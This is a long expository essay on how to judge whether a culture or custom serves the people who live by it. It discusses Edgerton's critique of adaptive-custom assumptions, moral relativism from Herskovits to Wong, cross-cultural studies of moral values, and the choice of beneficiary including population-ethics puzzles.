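# Standards for judging whether a culture serves the people who carry it

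## Fixing what is judged and what it is compared with

Missionaries, colonial officials, development economists, reformers inside a society and, less openly, anthropologists all judge whether a custom or a whole culture is good or bad for the people who live by it. They tend to mean different things by "good" and "bad". A rule that girls marry at 16, for example, may give a family more grandchildren but end the girls' schooling. One observer may then call the rule a success and another call it a harm, though both have their facts right. They lack a shared standard for what counts as a culture serving its people, and so for what an observer would have to measure.

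Culture, in this literature, means the beliefs, values, skills and practices that people acquire from others through teaching and imitation. The textbook *Anthropology* includes "everything from table manners to religion" and excludes what people inherit genetically. A cultural variant is one belief, value or practice that a person can adopt in place of another, such as marrying at 25 instead of 16. Carriers are the people who hold a variant or live by a culture.

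Some definitions of culture leave no room to ask whether a culture serves the people who carry it. The anthropologist Yehudi Cohen defined a culture as the inherited tools, institutions and ways of thinking that enable a group "to maintain life in a particular habitat". If culture is by definition what keeps people alive, no culture can fail its carriers.

Home remedies are a good reason to leave the question open. If a woman with a cough drinks a herbal tea that does nothing, her friends see her drink it for as long as she coughs, and some of those who are ill start drinking it too. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009) modelled this mathematically in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*. In the simplest version, a user wins converts only while she is ill and using the remedy, so the expected number of converts is the rate at which she wins them multiplied by the length of that time. With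 their figures of 12 converts a year and a two-month illness, a useless tea that nobody gives up gains about two converts per user, while a tea that cures the cough in one month gains one.

People do give up on remedies that fail them, and the full model includes this. Useless and even harmful remedies still spread best where users are persistent and most of them would have recovered anyway. The effect weakens, and can reverse, if people go on recommending a remedy after they recover or if the illness keeps coming back. These results are theoretical, with no field data, and they assume that onlookers cannot tell whether a remedy works.

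That assumption looks reasonable given how people report their results. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compares Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with a clinical trial of the diet. After six months, 93% of the reviewers who gave figures reported losing 10 kg or more, against 27% of the people in the trial. The diet did work to a degree, with trial participants losing about 7 kg on average, but its reputation was inflated, and a person choosing a diet from the reviews would have been badly misled. In *I fear maladaptive culture*, the economist Robin Hanson argues more generally that copying the best fishermen works well because anyone can see who catches more fish for the effort, but that copying gets less reliable as results get harder to see.

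### Four things to settle first

Neither popularity nor age proves that a custom serves its carriers. The judgement has to rest on other grounds, and it means little until the person making it has specified the object (one practice, a package of practices or a whole culture), the beneficiary, the standard and the comparison.

An old dispute about the Navajo involves all four. The anthropologists Clyde Kluckhohn and Dorothea Leighton reported that belief in witches made the Navajo afraid, led to violence and sometimes caused innocent people tragic suffering. They still thought the belief's benefits outweighed these harms, because it let people turn their hostility towards friends and relatives onto witches and stopped the rich and the ceremonially powerful from gaining too much power. In *Traditional Beliefs and Practices – Are Some Better than Others?* (2000), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton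 objected that Kluckhohn and Leighton never asked why the Navajo needed witches for these purposes when other societies had handled the same problems with less conflict.

One could judge the belief in witchcraft alone, or together with the accusations and violence that came with it. The verdict also depends on whose benefit counts, since the belief may serve the community but plainly does not serve a man whose neighbours accuse him of witchcraft. Kluckhohn and Leighton gave most weight to social cohesion, and Edgerton gave more to fear and suffering. The comparison matters as much as any of these. Kluckhohn and Leighton seem to have had in mind Navajo life with the same hostilities and no outlet for them, whereas Edgerton was thinking of societies with a better outlet. Witchcraft beliefs could easily serve people better than having no outlet but worse than having a better one.

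### Why the comparison is hard

No human group lives without culture, so a culture can only be compared with another culture or with a partly changed version of itself. This causes little trouble when judging tools. Edgerton often pointed out that every known population prefers steel axes to stone ones, and a steel axe does the same job while leaving much of the rest of life unchanged.

Most customs, unlike axes, have effects that depend on the other customs and conditions around them. *Sick Societies* (2017), a set of online chapter notes on Edgerton's book, contains two examples. The Dakota honoured the virtues of the warrior, and they became apathetic and depressed when the United States suppressed warfare after conquering them. Among the Maring of New Guinea, close relatives of a dead person could not enter the gardens to plant or harvest for several weeks. That is presumably bearable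 when deaths are rare, but when deaths became frequent, more and more healthy adults had to go without food while they mourned. An observer who looked at either custom in isolation would judge it differently depending on the year of the visit.

Carriers may also not know what a custom does for them. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies cultural evolution, calls a tradition "causally opaque" when the people who follow it cannot easily tell what it is for or how its steps fit together. They may then be tempted to drop a step that looks pointless, and Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* relays his argument that this can be dangerous. An outside observer is in the same position or a worse one, so failing to see a use for a custom is weak evidence that it has none.

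Circumstances unrelated to custom also affect how people fare. People in a malarial valley may die young whatever they believe. An essay in the bulletin Items & Issues (2000) recommends treating behaviour as the joint product of preferences (goals and values) and constraints (information, skills and material resources). A family may keep its daughters out of school because it thinks schooling is wrong for girls or because it can't pay, and the behaviour looks the same from outside.

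Poverty can account for much of an apparent effect. In *Corruption, Culture, and Markets* (2000), Lipset and Lenz found that countries with better democracy scores over 1972–1998 had less perceived corruption in 1998. When they adjusted for income per head, the estimated effect of democracy fell by about half, and when they added other factors, it was no longer statistically significant. Democracy is a political institution, but comparisons of customs across rich and poor countries face the same problem. Adjusting for income can also remove part of the effect of culture if, as Lipset and Lenz think, certain values help make countries rich.

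The best available comparisons hold the surroundings roughly constant. Mormons in California have some of the lowest death rates from cancer and heart disease ever recorded, and they share a climate and an economy with other Californians. This makes it more likely that something in their way of life protects them, but the comparison doesn't show which part, and people who stay in a strict church may differ from those who leave. Researchers can also follow one people through a change. Among the Sebei of Uganda, a prophet called Matui introduced a ritual in which the men of a parish swore together not to commit certain acts. Edgerton thinks the ritual was probably good for the Sebei because violence between clans fell. But other things may have changed in the same years.

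### The main standards

Once the object, the beneficiary and the comparison are clear, there is still the choice of what to measure. Five standards, or families of standards, come up again and again:

- Fitness: a culture serves its carriers if it raises their expected contribution of descendants, or of copies of their genes, to later generations.
- Subjective well-being: it serves them if they rate their own lives highly and report feeling well from day to day.
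- Capabilities and objective lists: it serves them if it gives them real opportunities to do or be things they have reason to value, such as being healthy or able to read, or if it provides the items on a list of things held to be good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.
- Reflective endorsement: it serves them if they would still approve of it after getting information, thinking it over and learning about the alternatives.
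- Group survival: it serves them if the community that carries it continues to exist.

A famine is bad by nearly all of these standards. Marrying at 25 instead of 16 is harder to judge, because it may mean fewer children but more schooling. The worldwide fall in birth rates raises the same conflict on a far larger scale.

### Edgerton's "Sick Societies"

Edgerton made an early attempt at the whole task in *Sick Societies* (1992). He asked whether there are valid criteria for calling one society less harmful to its members than another. He also asked whether harmful practices occur even in societies that have long lived in the same environment and, if so, why.

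Edgerton challenged an assumption he found throughout anthropology, that a custom which has lasted must do some good, or it would have disappeared. The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that even a bizarre tradition would make "adaptive sense" once somebody understood it. The anthropologist Marvin Harris held that social systems consist largely or entirely of useful traits. Edgerton replied that hardly anyone had checked. He picked a substantial number of ethnographies more or less at random and found that no more than a handful examined the harm that any belief or practice might do. He argued that nobody had shown customs to be generally useful, with the partial exception of economic practices. *Sick Societies* compares the idea that every existing society is well adapted to saying that all people are equally healthy because they are alive.

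Edgerton also cited a southern African kingdom that followed prophets who told its people to kill all their cattle and plant no crops, and starvation followed. The Nuer went hungry while a taboo kept them from eating chickens and eggs. Some Inuit avoided the lakes with the best fishing out of fear. The Ijaw of Nigeria wanted more children above all else, yet they killed all twins, even after the British colonial government declared it homicide. This case is perhaps the most telling, because the practice seems to defeat the Ijaw's own aim. A mother with too little milk for two babies might have lost both, but somebody would have to show this, and Edgerton complained that his colleagues took such defenses for granted.

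He argues that bad customs last because populations rarely debate how to hunt, farm or raise children. They keep what works just well enough that nobody sees an obvious need for change, and they avoid new methods that look risky, even ones that would produce more food. So a custom can survive for centuries without being the best available or even good.

This is enough to refute the claim that long-lived customs *must* be useful, since that takes only a few clear exceptions. It is much weaker evidence of how common harmful customs are, and Edgerton admits that nobody knows, because ethnographers so seldom looked. He concludes that a traditional practice may be neutral, may help some members of a society while harming others, or may harm everyone, and that an observer shouldn't assume any of these in advance.

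The book's definition of maladaptation is problematic. Edgerton gives three versions, which Bertonneau (2009) quotes in full in *Robert Edgerton's 'Sick Societies' (1992) Revisited*. In the first, maladaptation is "the failure of a population or its culture to survive" because of its own inadequate or harmful beliefs or institutions. In the second, it exists when enough members are so dissatisfied with their institutions or beliefs that this threatens "the viability of their society". In the third, it exists when beliefs or practices damage people's physical or mental health so much that they cannot meet their own needs or keep their social system going. None of these versions mentions descendants, whereas evolutionary biologists use the word more narrowly, for a trait that lowers its carriers' fitness compared with an available alternative.

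The tests are survival, satisfaction and health, and they can disagree, as two American communities in the book show. The Oneida colony in New York, founded in 1848, practised group marriage and forbade lasting attachments, even between mothers and their children. Its members rebelled, and the colony dissolved in 1879. Duddie's Branch was an isolated hollow in eastern Kentucky, home to 238 people in the mid-twentieth century, where the children were malnourished, nobody could read, and families lived on food aid from the county and state. Bertonneau counts Oneida as maladapted by the tests of survival and satisfaction, and Duddie's Branch by the test of health. But the chapter notes describe the people of Duddie's Branch as fiercely loyal to their way of life, so they appear to pass the test of satisfaction. It is also hard to tell how much of their condition was due to custom and how much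 to poverty and isolation, because there is no comparison with equally poor and isolated neighbours who lived differently.

The survival test is also ambiguous because it refers to "a population or its culture". A population can survive in good health while its culture disappears, as when a people gives up its language and religion and merges into a larger society. Even when both are in danger, someone has to show that the culture is to blame. Edgerton treats the Tasmanians as a leading case of maladaptation. When Europeans arrived, there were roughly 4,000 of them, with the simplest technology on record, and they had lost tools that their ancestors used. But the Europeans helped to destroy the Tasmanians, and Henrich explained the lost technology by demography in a 2004 paper. If a small, isolated population has trouble maintaining complex skills, the losses may be weak evidence about the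 merits of Tasmanian customs. A reviewer for Kirkus Reviews complained of circular reasoning in the account of how societies collapse in Edgerton's book. This is a real risk, because a culture's sickness cannot explain its collapse if the collapse is the evidence that it was sick.

Edgerton's definition also seems to leave out some of what he cares about. Dissatisfaction counts only if it endangers the society, and bad health counts only if people can no longer meet their needs or keep the system running. A custom could make half the population miserable for centuries and still pass all three tests if the society held together. Yet Edgerton writes with obvious anger about Tasmanian women, who did most of the work while the men treated them harshly and kept the best food from them. He also says that every society has practices that are maladaptive for at least some of its members. He can't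 say this under his own definition, because it measures harm to individuals mainly by its effect on the group.

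## Deciding whether an outside standard may be used at all

An outsider could apply any of the five standards to a culture, but a cultural relativist may object that no outsider should. If the relativist is right, there is little point in an outsider choosing between fitness and well-being as a measure of Navajo life, because only the Navajo may judge it. But "relativism" covers three separate claims, and people who accept one often assume they have to accept the other two.

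### Three claims and how they connect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates them roughly as follows:

- Descriptive relativism: societies disagree deeply and widely about morals, and the disagreements are much more significant than the agreements.
- Metaethical relativism: moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. "Polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another.
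- Normative relativism: people ought not to judge, or interfere with, societies whose morals differ from their own.

The philosopher David Wong's (1998) definition of normative relativism, in *Moral relativism*, covers both judging and interfering. But someone can judge a custom harmful without supporting interference. A doctor, for example, may conclude that a custom kills infants and still think banning it by force would do more harm.

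Descriptive relativism does not establish metaethical relativism. Two societies that seem to disagree morally may hold the same value but apply it in different conditions, or they may disagree about a fact, such as what happens to the soul after death. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, replies that this explains some disagreements but not others, such as those over eating animals or sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred. Even if he is right and no evidence or argument could settle these, it wouldn't follow that each side is right relative to its own society. Perhaps nobody knows the moral truth, or moral judgements are neither true nor false.

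Metaethical relativism doesn't establish normative relativism. "People ought to be tolerant" is itself a moral judgement, so on the relativist's view it may be true in some societies and false in others. Relativism gives a society whose code praises conquest no reason to leave its neighbours alone. Someone who rejects relativism can consistently hold that everyone has a duty of tolerance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports studies in which people who accept relativism tend to be more tolerant, but this psychological tendency doesn't show that one view implies the other.

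Most defenders of metaethical relativism limit it to morality and accept that science can be objective. They can agree that a food taboo left the Nuer hungrier, or that marriage at 16 ends a girl's schooling. They dispute the conclusion that the custom is therefore bad, because it depends on a standard by which hunger or schooling counts. The relativist objection therefore applies to the choice of a standard but not to most of the measuring.

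### What the anthropologists declared

Most Europeans of the colonial period thought their own morals superior, and the first anthropologists agreed with them. In the early twentieth century Franz Boas and his students in the United States, including Ruth Benedict and Melville Herskovits, attacked this assumption. Benedict's *Patterns of Culture* (1934) compares the Zuñi of New Mexico, the Dobuans of Melanesia and the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast of Canada. Benedict thought that each culture develops a few of the many human possibilities, and that the resulting ways of life are equally valid.

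Herskovits took the argument into politics in 1947, when UNESCO was gathering views for the United Nations commission on human rights. He replied with a "Statement on Human Rights", in which he argued that supposedly universal rights contained European and American ideas about the individual and private property, and would end up serving imperialism. *American Anthropologist* published the text that December. It is unclear how far he spoke for his profession. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, he wrote in a personal capacity and the text only later came to look like an official position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, describes it as issued by the Association.

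*Anthropologists and moral relativism*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, divides the 1947 text into three arguments. One is that individuals can be free only if their cultures are free, which appeals to a universal value. Another is that Europeans had behaved so badly that other peoples needed every possible barrier against them. The remaining argument, the only relativist one, is that each culture has its own moral standards and so should define its members' rights as it sees fit.

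The argument about European behaviour is probably the most persuasive of these, given how much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule in 1947. But it concerns who can be trusted with the power to interfere, and it assumes that colonial abuses were wrong even if the colonisers' own code allowed them.

Half a century later, members of the American Anthropological Association voted for a very different text, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), which takes the United Nations' Universal Declaration as its baseline. It states that people and groups have a right to realise their "capacity for culture", provided they don't diminish the same capacity in others. It gives anthropologists a duty to "protest and oppose such deprivation" when a culture denies this right to any of its own members. This is plainly an outside standard, though a vague one. It would rule out a custom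 of keeping girls from learning anything, but it is hard to say what it implies about marriage at 16.

The 2020 statement reaffirms that rights belong to all human beings. It also calls earlier attempts to write them down "culture-bound" and warns that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation on another. The Association moved far from Herskovits on whether universal standards exist, but it kept some of his suspicion about who formulates them.

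### Williams on tolerance and distance

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Interlude*, a chapter of his 1972 book *Morality*, called relativism "the anthropologist's heresy". He was criticizing a popular version, "vulgar relativism". On this view, calling a practice "right" can only mean that it is "right for a given society", which means, roughly, that it helps that society to function. From this, vulgar relativists conclude that it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

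The conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense meant to bind everyone, but the first step has ruled out any such use of the word. Williams's example is human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. A relativist says that it was "right for" the Ashanti, slides from there to saying that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right, and infers that outsiders had no business interfering. The theory allows only that non-interference was right for the outsiders' own society, in the sense of being useful to it. The relativist didn't mean this, and it may well be false.

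This argument defeats the combination of metaethical relativism and a universal duty of tolerance. A relativist can avoid it by giving up that duty, though many people find relativism attractive precisely because they think it supports the duty.

Williams also found the second step ambiguous, in the same way that Edgerton's survival test is. If a society is defined by its values, it trivially cannot survive without them, but if it is just its people and their descendants, most customs are not needed for its survival. He complained that some Welsh nationalists talked as if forgetting the Welsh language would literally kill the Welsh. He did think a possibility between these extremes was worth investigating, which is that people may survive the loss of an institution but live on "in a deracinated and hopeless condition". This resembles what happened to the Dakota after the suppression of warfare.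 An outsider who wants to abolish a custom needs to know about such effects, but knowing about them doesn't settle what to do.

Williams considered the Spanish soldiers who entered the Aztec temples with Cortés and were horrified by the sacrifices. He thought it absurd to call their horror merely parochial, since it showed that they saw the Aztecs as fellow human beings. Even if the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico, he argued, they weren't obviously obliged to stand by, just as a burglar who finds the householder trying to murder somebody isn't obviously obliged to stand by because he is trespassing. This doesn't justify the conquest, and Williams acknowledged that outsiders have often interfered with more brutality than they were trying to stop.

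Williams later defended a narrower view, the relativism of distance. On this view, whether moral appraisal is appropriate depends on whether the other way of life is a real option, meaning one that the person judging could adopt without losing her grip on reality. Nobody today could take up the outlook of a medieval samurai, so Williams held that calling that outlook just or unjust is inappropriate.

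The obvious objection to Williams is that a way of life could be unjust whether or not anyone can still live it. Even if he is right, his restriction barely limits the present task. People move and marry between most living cultures, so these cultures are real options for at least some outsiders. His restriction also concerns words such as "just", and would hardly stop a historian from saying that samurai often died young.

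### Who speaks for a culture

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams raised a different problem, notably in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). Relativists talk about "the moral code" of a culture, but its members often disagree about what that code is or what it requires. An ethnographer who writes that a people approves of a practice has usually learned this from particular informants, who may be the ones who benefit from the practice.

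Metaethical relativism needs a definite group and a definite code for moral truth to be relative to, and identifying them is a serious difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several versions of the problem. A person may belong to a religion that forbids abortion and a nation that permits it, and the relativist has to say which of them settles what is right for that person. If the authoritative code is whatever the members have agreed to, the agreement may reflect the power of a few over the rest. If it is whatever most people currently accept, a dissident who attacks one of its basic rules is wrong by definition.

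Relativists can answer in part that a code consists of a society's fundamental standards, and that people may misjudge what those standards imply. Some Americans argued against slavery before the Civil War, and on this account the country made moral progress by accepting the implications of values it already held. But someone has to decide which standards are fundamental, and slaveholders and slaves would have chosen different ones.

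When members of a culture disagree with each other, this weakens the objection that an outsider's standard overrides "their" view, because they may have no single view and some of them may already agree with the outsider. Their disagreement doesn't prove that the outsider's standard is correct.

### How much moral codes differ

In *Is It Good to Cooperate* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse ran the largest hand-coded test of descriptive relativism. They think morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, so they predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

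To test this, they took 60 well-documented societies from an archive of ethnographies and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Coders marked whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of the 962 resulting observations, 961 presented the behaviour as good. The exception concerned the Chuuk of the Pacific. One ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed dominance, although seven other paragraphs on the Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

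Respect for property appeared in 54 of the 60 societies, helping kin in 47 and fair division in only 9. Some values were probably present but unrecorded, since the researchers found more of the seven in societies that ethnographers had written more about.

This counts heavily against the idea that any rule praised in one place is condemned somewhere else. The 99.9% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Coders had instructions to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Two of the authors did the first coding. An independent coder who did not know the hypothesis then checked the paragraphs they had selected, and agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all, never about whether it expressed approval or disapproval.

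The categories are also very broad. Curry and colleagues note that societies differed considerably over who could own what, and that in some cases people could own each other, so a society that keeps slaves and one that forbids slavery can both count as respecting property. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality everywhere also covers sex and the treatment of the dead, which the seven rules largely leave out. Many of the customs that outsiders condemn fall in those areas. Agreement also doesn't make a rule good for the people who follow it. For example, deference to superiors might be praised almost everywhere partly because superiors influence what people praise.

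*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) later extended the work to 256 societies, using a computer program to count words associated with each of the seven values in the ethnographies. It again found most of the values in most societies and in all regions, with minor variations by region and by how people made their living. The method covers far more text, but it counts English words that ethnographers chose. An ethnographer who is very interested in feuds will use many words for revenge and loyalty, even if the people care more about other things.

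Neither study shows which value takes priority when two of them conflict. The 2019 coding recorded only whether a value was present, and Curry and colleagues say they could not measure how strongly people held it. From their reading, they had the impression that societies ranked the same values differently. Family seemed to come before the group in some places and after it in others, and some societies demanded revenge where others put solidarity first.

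Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, come closer to measuring priorities, because they asked people directly when one may sacrifice one life to save several. Across 70,000 responses to three dilemmas, they found the same general pattern in every country, but the strength of the preferences varied substantially. Three imaginary emergencies are a narrow basis for conclusions about whole moral codes, but the result is also consistent with cultures sharing values and weighting them differently.

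### Wong's pluralistic relativism

Wong's theory is meant to fit this picture, and it is probably the strongest version of relativism left. He holds that more than one morality can be true, but that human nature rules many out. People need to cooperate but are fairly self-interested, so one function of morality is to make cooperation possible, and any adequate morality will include some form of reciprocity. Another function is to help individuals flourish. People become capable agents with a settled identity largely through families and other close ties, so an adequate morality must leave room for those ties. A code that doesn't meet these requirements isn't true for a society just because the society accepts it.

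Many codes pass, and they often contain the same values with different priorities. Wong contrasts moralities centred on relationships, which stress the goods of family and community, with moralities centred on individual rights. In his comment on the 60-society study, he doubts that every serious conflict of values has a single correct resolution. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness over his father when the two conflict. It is hard to find a mistake of fact or logic on either side.

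Wong also avoids the inconsistency that Williams found. He argues that serious disagreement is inevitable, so any adequate morality must include "accommodation", a commitment to peaceful and non-coercive relations with people who disagree. He derives this from morality's function of promoting cooperation, which is the universal part of his theory. The drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that the case for accommodation doesn't strictly rest on relativism.

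An objectivist could accept most of this and still reject the label, because a better understanding of human nature might settle more of the conflicts, or it might be true for everyone that either ranking is permissible. Wong's theory also has the problem of internal disagreement, as Confucius and Xunzi show. If a society has not settled on a ranking, it is unclear which morality is true for it.

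It may not matter much for judging cultures who wins this argument. If Wong is right, an outsider can still condemn a code that wrecks cooperation or stunts the people who live by it. But if two codes both pass his tests, she can't call one better because it puts individual freedom above duty to parents.

### What a judge can still do

Even a thorough metaethical relativist can still judge other cultures. On the more common form of relativism, people judge others by the standards of the judge's own group, and the relativist denies only that these standards bind everyone. A judge who wants a culture's carriers to have reason to accept her verdict needs more than her own group's standards, and there are two ways to meet that need.

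A critic can judge a culture by its own standards, for example by asking whether killing twins deprived the Ijaw of some of the children they wanted. Carriers have a reason to listen to such criticism. But it depends on which standards the critic picks and who told her about them, and it is weak against a code that is both harsh and consistent. If everyone, including the women, sincerely held that women should eat last, there might be no contradiction to expose.

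A judge can instead use measures that the carriers accept, even if they did not invent them. Wong proposed a related test in 1984, that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to those others if they were rational and well informed. A judge can likewise ask whether the carriers would accept her measure under those conditions. Parents in very different societies would probably agree that the number of children who die before the age of five is relevant to how well they live. They might not accept years of schooling, and a list of goods drawn up abroad may strike them as Western. Consulting only chiefs or husbands would bring back the problem of who speaks for the culture.

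People who accept the same measures can also disagree about how much each should count. A mother and daughter may agree that both schooling and grandchildren matter, and still disagree about whether the daughter should marry at 16.

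## Deciding whose benefit counts

People who agree on a standard can still reach opposite verdicts on a custom if they consider its effects on different people. Tasmanian men, for example, kept the best food from the women. By the standard of nutrition alone, this custom served the men but harmed the women.

The main candidates for the beneficiary are:

- Each carrier: everyone counts, and an observer either adds up all the gains and losses or requires that nobody lose.
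- The average carrier: the observer divides the total by the number of people.
- The worst-off carrier: the custom is as good as the life of whoever fares worst under it.
- A lineage: a line of ancestors and descendants, which Robin Hanson appeals to when he argues about fitness.
- The group as a body: a clan, a church or a nation, treated as something that can itself do well or badly.
- People outside the culture whom it harms, such as the neighbours of a people who live by raiding.
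- Future generations.

An observer also has to decide who counts as a carrier. The twins whom the Ijaw killed did not live long enough to learn any culture, so a strict count of carriers would leave out the people the custom harmed most. A slave-owning society would score better if the observer classed its slaves as outsiders, even though nobody's life would have changed. The safest rule is probably to count everyone who lives under a culture's customs, whether or not they hold its beliefs.

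Whether a culture harms outsiders who never live under its customs is a separate question from whether it serves its carriers. If a people grows rich by raiding its neighbours, raiding serves that people and is still a terrible custom. An observer can report both findings, but the victims' losses don't make the culture bad for the raiders.

### Three imaginary cultures

Suppose that an observer can measure everyone's well-being on a single scale, where 0 is a life on the border of being worth living, and compares three cultures:

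| Culture | People | Well-being | Total | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | all at 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 100 | 50 at 9, 50 at 4 | 650 | 6.5 | 4 |
| C | 60 | all at 6 | 360 | 6 | 6 |

A has the highest total and B the highest average, while C does best by its worst-off members.

The case for using the total is that a unit of well-being is worth the same whoever has it, so more is always better. The main objection is that this favours large groups. A ranks above C even though everyone in A is worse off than everyone in C. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whose views Eric Wiland discusses in *What Is Group Well-Being?* (2022), finds it implausible that a billion extremely well-off people are worse off as a group than a much larger number who are barely well off.

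Using the average removes the advantage larger cultures have because of their size. The average is also what a newcomer can expect if she is equally likely to land in any position. But a few very fortunate people can make the average high even when the rest are miserable. Bradley imagines 99 unhappy people plus George, who is so well off that the group's average is higher than that of 100 moderately well-off people. The average can also rise without anybody's life improving. If the 50 people at 4 in culture B died or left, its average would go from 6.5 to 9. Bradley still thinks the average is the most plausible of the measures he considers, though Wiland thinks it is too early to settle on any of them.

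Some people judge a culture by its worst-off carrier because they think that those who fare worst have the strongest claim, and that gains to others can't make up for their losses. The drawback is that no one else's welfare counts. By this rule, C is better than a culture with 59 people at 9 and one at 5, even if that one person is at 5 because of an incurable illness unrelated to custom.

A compromise is to give extra weight to gains for the badly off without ignoring everyone else. Suppose the observer averages the logarithms of the scores, so that a rise from 4 to 6 counts as much as a rise from 6 to 9. B and C then tie. C wins if she gives the badly off slightly more weight than this, and B wins if she gives them slightly less. She has no obvious way to determine the right weight.

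### When a custom serves some carriers at others' cost

Suppose the 50 people at 9 in culture B are men and the 50 at 4 are women. Nobody is at the average of 6.5, and someone who says that a custom is "good for the culture" may have no particular person's benefit in mind, or only the men's. Those who benefit could instead be elders who control whom the young may marry, or priests who live on other people's offerings.

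In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin describes a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged or endangered cultural groups. According to a Times Higher Education reviewer, she argues that most religions and minority cultures subordinate women, so giving such groups rights strengthens their elites. The argument is strongest where those elites speak for the group, and weaker for a right such as schooling in a minority's own language, which may help women at least as much as men.

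Economists often use a test named after Vilfredo Pareto, under which a change is an improvement only if at least one person gains and nobody loses. To apply it to a custom, an observer has to know how each person would fare with the custom and without it, so averages are not enough. But she does not have to compare one person's well-being with another's, which many people doubt anyone can do.

Few changes to real customs would pass the Pareto test. Say a reform in culture B raised the women from 4 to 6 and lowered the men from 9 to 8. The total would rise from 650 to 700, the average to 7 and the worst-off to 6, but the reform would fail because the men lose. The test therefore protects whoever benefits from the existing arrangement. It's more useful for finding customs that serve nobody. If the Nuer taboo on chickens and eggs left everyone hungrier and gave no one anything in return, dropping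 it would pass.

A veil-of-ignorance test asks which culture a person would choose if she didn't know who in it she would be. She has to know what life is like in every position, but not her own sex, age or rank. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used this device, and they drew different conclusions from it. Harsanyi gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, so she picks the highest average, which is B. Rawls denied that she could rely on such probabilities and thought she would protect herself against the worst position, which leads to C. (He meant this for choosing the basic institutions of a society rather than for judging customs one by one.)

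The test can even favour A if we assume 200 possible people, all of whom exist in A but only 60 of whom exist in C, and count never existing as 0. The chooser can then expect 5 in A, 3.25 in B and 1.8 in C. The veil is a good way to stop a husband or a priest from arguing for his own advantage, but it doesn't settle which of the three measures to use, because the result depends on what the chooser may assume about her chances and on whether she can be sure of existing.

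### People who do not exist yet

Culture influences whom people marry, at what age, and how many children they have, so it also influences who is born, which makes future people a special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Most people think she should wait several years, because she could then give a child a better start. But a child conceived later would come from a different egg and sperm and would be a different person. If the child she has now leads a hard life that is still worth living, it is difficult to say her decision made this child worse off, since the child would otherwise never have existed.

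This is the non-identity problem, and it applies to the choice between marrying at 16 and at 25. It also affects judgements about history. Small changes in when people conceive change which children they have, and over several generations these changes spread through a whole population. Few of the Sebei born long after the prophet Matui's time would exist if he had never introduced his oath ritual, so it is hard to say that the ritual left them better or worse off. The encyclopedia describes the same difficulty for reparations. The people who were enslaved are still victims, but most of their descendants, who may live with the effects of slavery, would not have been born without it.

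The problem doesn't arise when a custom affects somebody who would exist with or without it. A ten-year-old girl whose parents keep her out of school would be the same girl if she went. Observers can judge many disputed customs this way, including how adults feed, teach and punish children. Difficulties begin when an observer compares whole cultures over generations, or judges a custom by its effect on children not yet conceived.

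Philosophers disagree about how to treat such cases.

**Person-affecting views** hold, in Parfit's phrase, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". Jan Narveson captured their appeal when he said that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. However, a great deal of harmful conduct then seems to escape criticism. In another of Parfit's cases, a community uses up its resources and lives slightly better for two centuries, after which the quality of life is much lower. If the choice also changes who is born, and the later people have lives worth living, the choice makes none of them worse off.

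Some philosophers accept this conclusion. David Boonin suggests that it looks wrong only because people confuse such cases with ordinary ones, in which a low quality of life is a sign that somebody has been made worse off. The encyclopedia seems right to reply that people who understand the difference still think it wrong to use up the resources. Others keep the person-affecting view but argue that a choice can be bad for someone without making her worse off than she would have been.

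**The total view** ranks outcomes by the sum of future people's well-being, regardless of who those people are. It agrees with what Parfit called the No-Difference View. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, that view implies that if a prospective mother should undergo a treatment for her child's sake, she should also postpone her pregnancy if doing so would let her have a healthier child, even though a different child would be born.

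But the total view also leads to the repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people "with a very high quality of life", some much larger population would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living (original wording quoted in Ryberg 2019, *Repugnant Conclusion*). On a smaller scale, a culture of 11,000 people at 0.1 has a total of 1,100 and so ranks above A, B and C.

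Some philosophers reply that this conclusion is less repugnant than it looks, or that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it. It is also implausible to ignore the number of people altogether. *Population Ethics* points out that nearly everyone thinks our world of about eight billion people is better than a world with one person who is slightly better off than today's average.

**The average view** avoids the repugnant conclusion and explains why the 14-year-old should wait. But it implies that having a very happy child is wrong if the people already alive are even happier. Worse, it implies that if everyone's life is hellish, adding people with slightly less hellish lives is an improvement, even if those lives are still far worse than no life at all.

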